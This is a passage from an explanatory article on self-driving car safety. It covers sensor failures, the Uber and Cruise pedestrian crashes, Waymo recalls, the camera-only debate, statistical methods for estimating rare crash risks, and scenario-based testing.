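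Heavy snow, a power fault or dirt across a shared housing can make the camera and lidar fail together. Shared causes in software are harder to notice. If the people who labeled the training images never labeled overturned trucks, networks trained on those labels may ignore an overturned truck whether they use camera or lidar data. Waymo processes data from each type of sensor separately before combining them, as its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained in a talk covered in Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026). This should prevent some shared errors, but one program still combines the results.

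A developer can estimate the shared fraction by collecting cases in which the camera missed an object and counting how often the lidar missed it too. Among 10,000 camera misses, the developer would expect one lidar miss if the two sensors failed independently, but about 100 if the shared fraction were 1 percent. To find these cases, the developer needs a third way to know the object was there, such as radar or a person reviewing the recording.

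Designers who combine sensors must also decide what the car does when they disagree. If the car brakes whenever either sensor shows an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of both. Two sensors that each produce a false alarm every 1,000 miles would together cause a needless stop about every 500 miles. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms, but the car then misses any object that either sensor misses, about two in 10,000. Most designs compromise by weighting each sensor according to the conditions, for example by relying more on radar in fog.

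### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car had a safety driver. The NTSB reconstructed what the software had recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Expected movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not toward the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
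| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | None, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, but partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car was traveling at about 44 mph (19.7 meters per second), so it was roughly 110 meters away when radar first detected her. If it had responded in half a second and braked at 7 m/s², it would have stopped in 38 meters. The car would have passed a test that checked only whether its sensors detected her in time.

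Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. A computer needs some of that history to tell walking from standing. If each position can be off by 10 centimeters, two positions taken a tenth of a second apart give a speed with a typical error of 1.4 meters per second, which is walking pace. Over a full second, the error falls to 0.14 meters per second. Because the software kept discarding the history, the woman repeatedly looked like a stationary object while she was walking. Uber also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

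When the software finally recognized the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Because of false alarms, Uber had added this delay to give the safety driver time to take over. She was looking at her phone, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate management of safety risks as a contributing factor. This reason for the delay wouldn't apply to a driverless car, which has no safety driver to take over.

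### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had mislocated the woman at the moment of contact and classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car. One of the side cameras showed her legs the whole time, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. The car stopped for good only when it detected a problem with its wheels.

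A different requirement might have kept the car still. After any contact, the car would have to account for everyone who was nearby just before the contact, and it could not move until it had. If the software loses track of someone right next to the bumper, it should assume they are still there until a sensor or a remote assistant shows otherwise. Some cars would block a lane unnecessarily, but that is much less harmful than driving over someone.

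Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 so that they would stay stopped after such a crash. It estimated that, without the recall, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year after the recall.

### A towed truck, a pole and a chain

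Waymo's early recalls involved less harm but similar mistakes. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

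The software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The report doesn't describe the error in detail, but the software may have assumed that the pickup would move the way its wheels pointed, as vehicles normally do, when another vehicle was pulling it along at an angle to them. More sensors would not have corrected that assumption. Having two cars didn't help either, because both ran the same software. Waymo updated 444 vehicles between December 20 and January 12.

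The next recall, in June 2024, covered 672 vehicles that might fail to avoid "a pole or similar object", according to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Campaign 24E049000*. An empty Waymo car had hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo said at the time that its software had given the pole a low damage score, a prediction that hitting it would do little harm. The map also lacked the alley's hard edge, and Waymo corrected both errors. A test that checked only whether the car detected the pole would have missed the wrong score, which the planner uses to decide how much room to leave.

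Collisions with chains and gates took longer to fix. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions with such barriers since December 2022. Waymo disclosed nine more, the last of which happened on December 11, 2024. None caused an injury. The company had already identified the weakness when the investigation began, and a software release dated November 7, 2024 greatly reduced it, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). That release didn't reach the whole fleet until December 26, so the final collision may have involved a car with the older software. The recall covered 1,212 vehicles.

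Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the barriers, how it responded to them, or both, but didn't say how many collisions had each cause. As with the closed freeway lanes in 2026, an outside reviewer can't tell from this whether better sensors would have helped.

One way to deal with unusual objects is to add a model with broader knowledge. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which learns from both images and text, to interpret scenes such as an officer directing traffic at a crash. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), these models reason well but are too slow for real-time control and judge space poorly. They supply hints to a faster system, and might recognize a truck under tow from far off, but they are less useful when a chain appears 10 meters ahead.

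### Whether cameras are enough

Tesla uses no lidar, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, called "a fool's errand" in 2019. In January 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said that self-driving is "not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's need AI not sensors claim*. He argues that the cameras already capture enough information and that the hard part is extracting it.

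There is a good case for this view. People drive using mainly their eyes, and many of the failures described above happened after the sensors had worked correctly. Cameras are also cheaper. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that serving the American ride-hailing market would take millions of vehicles, so a cheaper car could spread much sooner. If that car were safer than human drivers, the delay caused by costlier sensors would lead to more injuries. Musk has also asked which sensor the car should trust when they disagree. This is a real difficulty, although engineers have ways to handle it.

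Dolgov accepts that a camera-only car could roughly match a human driver, but argues that weak sensing stops safety from improving much beyond that level. He gives the example of a dust storm in Phoenix in which lidar could detect a pedestrian when the cameras showed almost nothing. Software cannot recover a pedestrian who left no trace in the image. His colleague Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that visibility was far worse when Waymo trained models without one or more of the sensor types. But Waymo has an interest in this conclusion, and the comparison would be more convincing if outsiders could repeat it.

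The driving record doesn't settle the matter yet, because Tesla has driven far too few driverless miles to compare serious crashes. By August 2026 Waymo had logged 220 million rider-only miles and Tesla had reported 380,000 driverless miles, according to Carscoops. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026), an article in the German engineering weekly VDI nachrichten, concluded that neither camera-only cars nor cars with additional sensors reliably recognize unusual scenarios. Waymo's recalls support that conclusion for the cars with additional sensors.

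The most detailed public evidence on cameras in poor visibility comes from an NHTSA investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, separate from the one into traffic violations. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether the software detects when its view has deteriorated and alerts the driver in time to respond.

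NHTSA identified nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. NHTSA learned of further crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's responses. In each, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has changed the system that detects poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to underreporting.

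In July, NHTSA asked Tesla how far its system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and for the reasons behind a 2024 update that changed a visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA later extended the deadline for eight of the answers, including the one about the radar document, to September 23 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). As of August 6, the date of that memo, the agency had not concluded whether the cars have a defect.

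These crashes show that a camera system can lose its view without detecting the loss. A late alert at least gives a driver a chance to brake, but a driverless car has to detect the problem and respond by itself. The crashes can't show that cameras are worse than a combination of sensors, because NHTSA has no matching count for similar cars with radar.

Slowing down can make up for weaker sensors if the car knows how far it can see. With half a second to respond and braking at 4 m/s², a car that can see 40 meters ahead can drive at up to 36 mph and still stop for a stationary object. A camera-only car could therefore be safe at a modest speed on a foggy city street. At 65 mph, it needs to see 120 meters ahead. If low sun or a dust cloud suddenly cuts its view to 40 meters on a freeway, it is going too fast to stop within that distance, and braking hard could cause a crash with a driver behind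 whose view is just as limited. A company that wants to run camera-only cars on freeways has to show that they can anticipate such a loss of visibility, or that it happens rarely enough to accept.

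## Estimating the risk from events too rare to observe

A company that accepts a failure because it is rare has to show how rare it is. Showing this for the worst outcomes takes a great deal of driving. American roads had about one death per 92 million miles in 2013, so a fleet could drive for years without killing anyone and still be more dangerous than human drivers.

### What a clean record proves

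Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, the expected number is *λn*, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−*λn*). Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

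By the rule of three, if a fleet drives *n* miles without an event, the 95 percent upper limit on the event rate is about 3/*n*. For 30 million miles without an event, that limit is about one event per 10 million miles. The true rate may be far lower, but there isn't enough mileage to establish that.

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. They calculated how far driverless cars must go without a death to show that they match the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a hundred test cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

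Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes far longer, because testers have to tell two similar counts apart. If a car causes 20 percent fewer deaths than people do, we would expect about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles instead of 54. But chance typically moves a count of 43 up or down by about 6.6, its square root. A test at 95 percent confidence requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or 11 deaths, so 5 billion miles are barely enough, and the car would still fail half the time by chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80 percent chance of passing requires 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the car is only 5 percent better. The expected gap grows in proportion to the miles driven, but the random variation grows only with their square root, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed.

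Large improvements are easier to show. A car with a death rate 80 percent lower than that of human drivers would have an 87 percent chance of passing after 578 million miles.

RAND's conclusion that a company can't prove its cars are safe by test driving them before release still holds for a newcomer. A large commercial fleet can drive enough miles to provide that evidence, but only long after the company has decided to launch. Waymo (2026) reported in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a rate that adds up to 275 million miles in about 16 months.

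### Waymo's record

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. It publishes crash rates and percentage reductions, from which the approximate counts in this table follow:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
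| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Three serious crashes is a small number, but it is informative because 58 were expected. If we treat the 58 as exact, the 95 percent interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from 85 to 99 percent.

Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes through March, while the company expected human drivers to have had 1.2. That is a 100 percent reduction, but human drivers would also have had no serious crashes 30 percent of the time.

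The human benchmark is itself an estimate. Waymo's researchers build it in four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and estimated miles for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, that makes one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo counts its own cars the second way, so the benchmark must do the same.
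3. For the any-injury category, they adjust for the 32 percent of injury crashes that the police never hear about. They make no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes.
4. They weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there.

For example, if people in a city have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do half their driving in each, their average is four. If Waymo does 80 percent of its driving downtown, weighting these rates by Waymo's mileage raises its benchmark to 5.2.

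Waymo's researchers applied these methods to 56.7 million miles of driving through January 2025 in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They sorted crashes into eleven types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than people. Waymo's rate was furthest below the human rate for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, at 96 percent lower (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent).

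By June 2026 the reduction at intersections was still 96 percent, but it was 48 percent for front-to-rear crashes, which now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of these front-to-rear crashes, the other vehicle probably ran into the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

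### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo doesn't report a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the figures for a rough estimate. The study, by researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo with human drivers on surface streets in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than RAND's because it counts every driver in a fatal crash.

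Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have 1.1. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

The first fatal crash happened on January 19, 2025. An empty Waymo was stopped at a red light in San Francisco with another car behind it when an SUV hit the line of cars at high speed, killing one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Understanding AI also describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to enter a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider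 died in the hospital. Both crashes fit Waymo's definition of "serious injury or worse", so they should be among its three crashes in that category.

If these were the only fatal crashes through June 2026, Waymo had two, compared with about six expected at the human rate. The 95 percent interval for Waymo's fatal crash rate is 0.1 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate of 2.2. Waymo's rate is probably lower, but fatal crashes alone don't yet establish that. A man also died in Dallas in August after another car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That crash is outside the period and the five areas covered by Waymo's data.

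### Objections to the comparison

Much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and critics want more independent studies, as Quartz reported. Waymo answers that its papers were peer reviewed and that anyone can download its data and repeat the analysis. The IIHS study is a better answer because its researchers made their own comparison. They read reports of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised cars from several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that only 22 percent of the crashes met this standard, including 64 involving driverless Waymos. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent below that of human drivers (interval 60 to 75 percent). The reduction for injury crashes was 81 percent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. However, the mileage data and crash descriptions still came from the company.

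The two studies differ sharply on San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Much of the difference comes from the human benchmark. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles are within about 2 percent of the IIHS rates, but its San Francisco benchmark is 3.6 times as high, at about 4.6 per million miles against 1.27. IIHS averaged over the whole urbanized area, while Waymo gave more weight to the places where its cars drive, which may be much busier. Waymo's choice is reasonable, but its result for the city depends heavily on it. Even against the lower IIHS benchmark, Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 would be 47 percent lower.

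Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But even if excluding bad driving halved the expected number of serious crashes from 58 to 29, Waymo's three would still be 90 percent fewer. Waymo also did better than people driving recent models, with 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles in a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, though this figure is based on just two claims.

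Part of Waymo's advantage may come from driving more on slow streets. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human crashes. Differences in time of day may instead make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. About 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent for people, and Waymo can't adjust for the higher risk at night because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so its record can't resolve California's concerns about closed lanes.

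Empty cars also lower the injury count, since nobody inside can get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28 percent of driverless-car crashes led to an injury, compared with 66 percent of crashes with human drivers. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and airbag crashes fell by 82 percent too. This is persuasive for the overall result, but the exact injury figures still make the cars' driving look safer than it is.

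The comparison also leaves out crashes in which the Waymo made no physical contact, because police data don't count vehicles without contact either. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers in the truck complained of back pain. Human drivers also cause crashes without contact, but they seldom stop in a freeway lane, so excluding these crashes may favor driverless cars.

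### How long old miles count

Waymo's record combines miles driven on many versions of its software. A new release can fix old faults, but it can also add new ones, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Miles driven on earlier versions are therefore weaker evidence about the current one.

Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, and that recent miles dominate because its fleet has grown so much. About 37 percent of its miles date from the first half of 2026. The reduction in serious crashes has held steady, at 92 percent through December 2025, 94 percent through March and 95 percent through June. The last two figures imply no new serious crashes in the second quarter, when human drivers would have had about eight. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the recent rate is about 40 percent of the human benchmark. The second-quarter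 count could still rise, because Waymo adds a serious crash only after it obtains the police report.

There is much less evidence about any single software release. After one week and 4 million miles without a serious crash, the upper limit on the serious crash rate is 0.75 per million miles, more than three times the human benchmark of 0.21. The fleet needs three and a half weeks without a serious crash to bring the limit down to the benchmark. For deaths, it needs the full 16 months, by which time the company will have replaced the software.

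Insurers face the same problem when they set prices. They use a credibility weight, the share of a forecast that comes from a group's own record. The rest comes from a wider average. If a city has two crashes per million miles, the average is six and the weight is 0.3, the forecast is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8 crashes per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles. The weights for whole cities were only 0.12 to 0.46, even though the data included very minor crashes. The weight would be lower still for one software version in one city, or for serious crashes alone.

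### What other operators publish

No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but most other American operators don't, so their crash rates per mile can't be known, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Operator | Published driverless miles | Public information on crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, by city | Federal reports with descriptions, and data for download |
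| Tesla | 380,000 | Federal reports with most details redacted |
| Zoox | None or very limited | Federal reports with descriptions |
| May Mobility | None or very limited | Federal reports with descriptions |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | More than 118 million | No official crash data from China |

Tesla's mileage is too low to support a conclusion even about minor injuries. If Tesla had driven all 380,000 miles without an injury, the upper limit on its injury crash rate would still be 7.9 per million miles, about twice Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. Apollo Go has driven enough miles for a comparison, but outsiders don't have its crash count.

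Jang compared the mix of crash types, which made it possible to include operators that publish no mileage. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes from the operators' descriptions, and its results matched the coded data only 74 percent of the time, though Jang's checks suggest that these errors don't explain the single-vehicle result. A more basic limit is that the method can't show how often an operator's cars crash, because an operator with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

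The federal data can also mislead anyone comparing companies. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "none" in the crashes from 2021 to 2024 would therefore find 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

### How a good average can hide a hazard

A crash rate averages over everything a car has encountered. If there were 10,000 kinds of unusual hazard, and a fleet met each kind once in a billion miles on average, it would meet one of these hazards about every 100,000 miles. For Waymo's fleet, that would be about 40 a week. But each kind would have only a 24 percent chance of appearing in 271 million miles, so over that distance the fleet would have met about 2,400 kinds and missed the other 7,600.

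Suppose that the car kills someone every time it meets any of five particular kinds of rare event. Together, these would cause one death per 200 million miles, nearly half the American rate in 2013. There would still be a 26 percent chance that none of the five had occurred yet, in which case the crash record would contain no evidence of them.

The rule of three also assumes that events are independent, which fails when one fault affects a whole fleet. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, which seems to have caused several crashes, according to Understanding AI. For failures like this, days in service matter more than miles driven. If a fleet has run for 2,000 days without such a failure, the rule gives an upper bound of one every 667 days, whether the fleet has 100 cars or 10,000.

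The events that matter most for safety are so rare that ordinary driving data contain almost no information about them, a problem engineers call the curse of rarity. Estimating a rate to within 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence, takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 events, however rare they are. Kalra and Paddock estimate that, at the human death rate, this would require 8.8 billion miles of driving. A car ten times safer would need 88 billion miles, so the remaining risk gets harder to measure as the car improves.

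Rarity also slows learning. If one recorded clip in a million shows a pedestrian climbing out of a manhole, a network that trains on 1,000 clips at a time will get such a clip in only about one of every 1,000 training rounds. Developers can select or simulate extra examples of dangerous cases, but only the kinds they have thought of.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Engineers can use the kinds of hazard a fleet has met only once to estimate how likely it is to meet a new kind. Suppose they have logged 2,000 unusual encounters over 20 million miles and sorted them into kinds, and 60 of those kinds appear exactly once. The chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is then about 60/2,000, or 3 percent. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

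The estimate works because we can treat each encounter in the log as if it were the next one on the road. If we remove it, the remaining 1,999 include another of its kind unless that kind appeared only once. Sixty of the 2,000 encounters were the only one of their kind, so the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 60 in 2,000.

The fleet in this example has an unusual encounter every 10,000 miles and meets a new kind about every 333,000 miles. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the car handles new kinds of encounter. If one in 1,000 of them leads to a serious injury, such crashes happen once in 333 million miles. If one in ten does, they happen once in 3.3 million miles, which is worse than Waymo's human benchmark of one in 4.8 million for all serious crashes. Engineers can estimate the rate of new encounters from the log, but they need other tests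 to find out how the car handles them.

The same log also gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds. If 60 kinds appear exactly once and 30 appear exactly twice, a standard formula gives 60²/(2 × 30) = 60 unseen kinds. There may be many more, because extremely rare kinds don't affect either count.

Both estimates depend on how finely the engineers sort situations into categories. If they separate people in the road by clothing, posture and lighting, nearly every encounter with one counts as new, whereas almost none do if "person in the road" is a single category. The estimates are also valid only if the next miles resemble the previous ones. Engineers can't use a log from Phoenix to estimate how many new situations a car will meet in its first winter in a snowy city.

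### Adding belief to the miles

Road miles alone can't establish the risk before a launch, so an assessor has to combine them with other evidence, such as the quality of the engineering and the results of tests. Bayesian inference does this by starting with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible crash rates, and updating it as evidence comes in. But few assessors can justify a probability for every possible rate, and an optimistic prior can make a weak record look convincing.

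Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor makes a limited claim, such as "I am 90 percent confident that the death rate is at most one tenth of the human rate." The method then assumes the least favorable prior that fits the claim. Let *θ* be the stated confidence, *ε* the rate in the claim and *p* the highest acceptable rate. After *n* miles without a death, the least favorable prior puts all the belief in a good car exactly at *ε*, the rate within the claim that fits a clean record worst. It puts the rest just above *p*, the unacceptable rate that fits it best. The assessor's confidence that the rate is acceptable is then at least

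*θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*))

With *p* at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and *ε* at a tenth of that, the distance needed to reach 95 percent confidence is:

| Confidence before driving (*θ*) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An assessor who is already 90 percent confident that the car is safe enough needs less than a third of RAND's 275 million miles, while a skeptic needs nearly twice as many.

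The miles help only if the assessor claims something more specific than that the car is probably no worse than people. With that claim alone, *ε* equals *p*, the exponentials cancel, and the confidence stays at *θ* however many miles the car drives without failure. The least favorable prior then describes a car that is just barely acceptable or just barely not, and both are almost equally likely to produce a clean record.

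The formula also covers only a record without deaths. After one death, the least favorable prior would put the belief in a good car at a death rate of zero. The death rules out that rate, so confidence in the car would collapse. To avoid this, the assessor also has to state and justify a minimum rate. Waymo's two fatal crashes would require this step, unless the assessor counted only deaths that the car caused.

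The result then depends on whether the assessor's initial 90 percent confidence is justified. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, argue that this confidence needs a sound basis that doesn't require extensive new driving. They simulate a car that moves at random between eight states, such as driving fast through an intersection and braking for a hazard there. In the hazardous states, the perception system detects the hazard in time, detects it late or misses it, and each outcome carries some chance of a crash. Running the model many times gives an accident rate that engineers can trace back to particular weaknesses.

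Such a model replaces one unobservable rate with many that engineers can measure, because hazards and perception errors are far more common than deaths. But some of these events are also rare. In the recorded driving that Popov and colleagues used, drivers went directly from crossing an intersection at speed to braking hard inside it only twice, too few times to estimate the rate with any precision.

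## Testing the car by scenario

Test driving seldom produces the most dangerous situations, so engineers stage them. They write scenarios that specify the road, the road users, their movements and the conditions, then run them as tests on a closed track or in simulation. If a car would encounter a particular kind of cut-in, where another vehicle moves into its lane just ahead, once in a million miles, engineers can test it a hundred times in an afternoon. The usefulness of the results depends on which scenarios the engineers choose and how closely each one resembles the road.

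### One cut-in at three levels of detail

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) defined three levels at which engineers can describe a scenario. Here they are for a car that cuts in, with illustrative values:

| Level | Form | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Words | A car in the next lane moves over in front of the driverless car |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Gap of 1 to 40 meters; other car 0 to 8 meters per second slower |
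| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Gap of 3 meters; other car 4 meters per second slower |

Engineers can draw any number of concrete scenarios from one logical scenario. A concrete scenario becomes a test case when they add a pass criterion, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020).

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, University of Michigan, October 2026) defines each test cut-in by just two parameters, the gap and the speed difference when the other car starts to move sideways. The other car then holds its speed and doesn't react. To learn which combinations occur in real traffic, the team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a dataset of recorded driving.

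They graded each combination by how hard the driverless car would have to brake. The earlier braking formula, *v*²/(2*d*), applies here with *v* as the closing speed and *d* as the gap, if we ignore the time it takes to react. At a closing speed of 4 meters per second, the grades work out as follows:

| Gap | Braking needed | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.6 m/s² | Low |
| 3 m | 2.7 m/s² | Medium |
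| 1.5 m | 5.3 m/s² | High |
| 1 m | 8.0 m/s² | Infeasible |

The boundaries between risk levels come mostly from human driving. After a cut-in, about one driver in ten braked harder than 1.96 m/s², where medium risk begins, and one in a hundred braked harder than 4.41 m/s², where high risk begins. Above 7.06 m/s², the tires would lose their grip even on a dry road. The team left out the infeasible and trivial cases, leaving 36 cut-ins to test.

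### Where scenarios come from

Engineers often begin by listing combinations of scenario elements. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo's engineers combine types of road user, positions, maneuvers and road features, then delete the combinations that can't lead to a conflict. For example, if two cars approach from opposite directions and both turn right, their paths don't cross.

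Waymo then checks the list against crash records to make sure it includes every known type of crash. These records contain little information about how the vehicles moved in the seconds before impact, so Waymo also uses dashcam video and studies that record people's everyday driving.

Driving logs supply realistic speeds and distances but contain few dangerous moments. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, cite Waymo research in which 11 rare kinds of scenario, such as an out-of-control motorcycle, made up 0.03 percent of the data from 6.4 million miles. Their own software ranks recorded clips by predicted risk, so that people have fewer to watch. It ranks a hazardous clip above an ordinary one about 79 percent of the time, so a team that watched only the top of the list would still miss some hazardous clips.

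A near miss is a good starting point for new tests. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that replays the seconds around a near miss in simulation with small changes, such as replacing the original vehicle with a faster one. The tool exposed 129 percent more failures than choosing moments at random.

Generative models can produce situations that no driving log contains. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use one language model to write scenarios from a system's requirements and a second to criticize them before they go into a simulator. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that a well-written scenario may still describe motion that no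 vehicle could perform. They also found that the field has no standard way to measure a scenario's quality.

ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, organizes the search for dangerous scenarios by cause. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), it grew out of work by Japanese carmakers and combines three groups of risk factors, which affect perception, traffic and control of the vehicle. For instance, low sun might dazzle the cameras just as another car cuts in on a wet road. Ten factors in each group would give 1,000 combinations. Under the standard, the car should avoid a crash in reasonably foreseeable combinations, or at least reduce the harm.

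### What counts as passing

Some cut-ins are so close that no driver could avoid a crash, so requiring zero collisions makes little sense. ISO 34502 lets a developer set a limit on how often the car may behave hazardously. Alternatively, the developer can require the car to prevent every crash that a competent and careful human driver would prevent, which requires a model of that driver.

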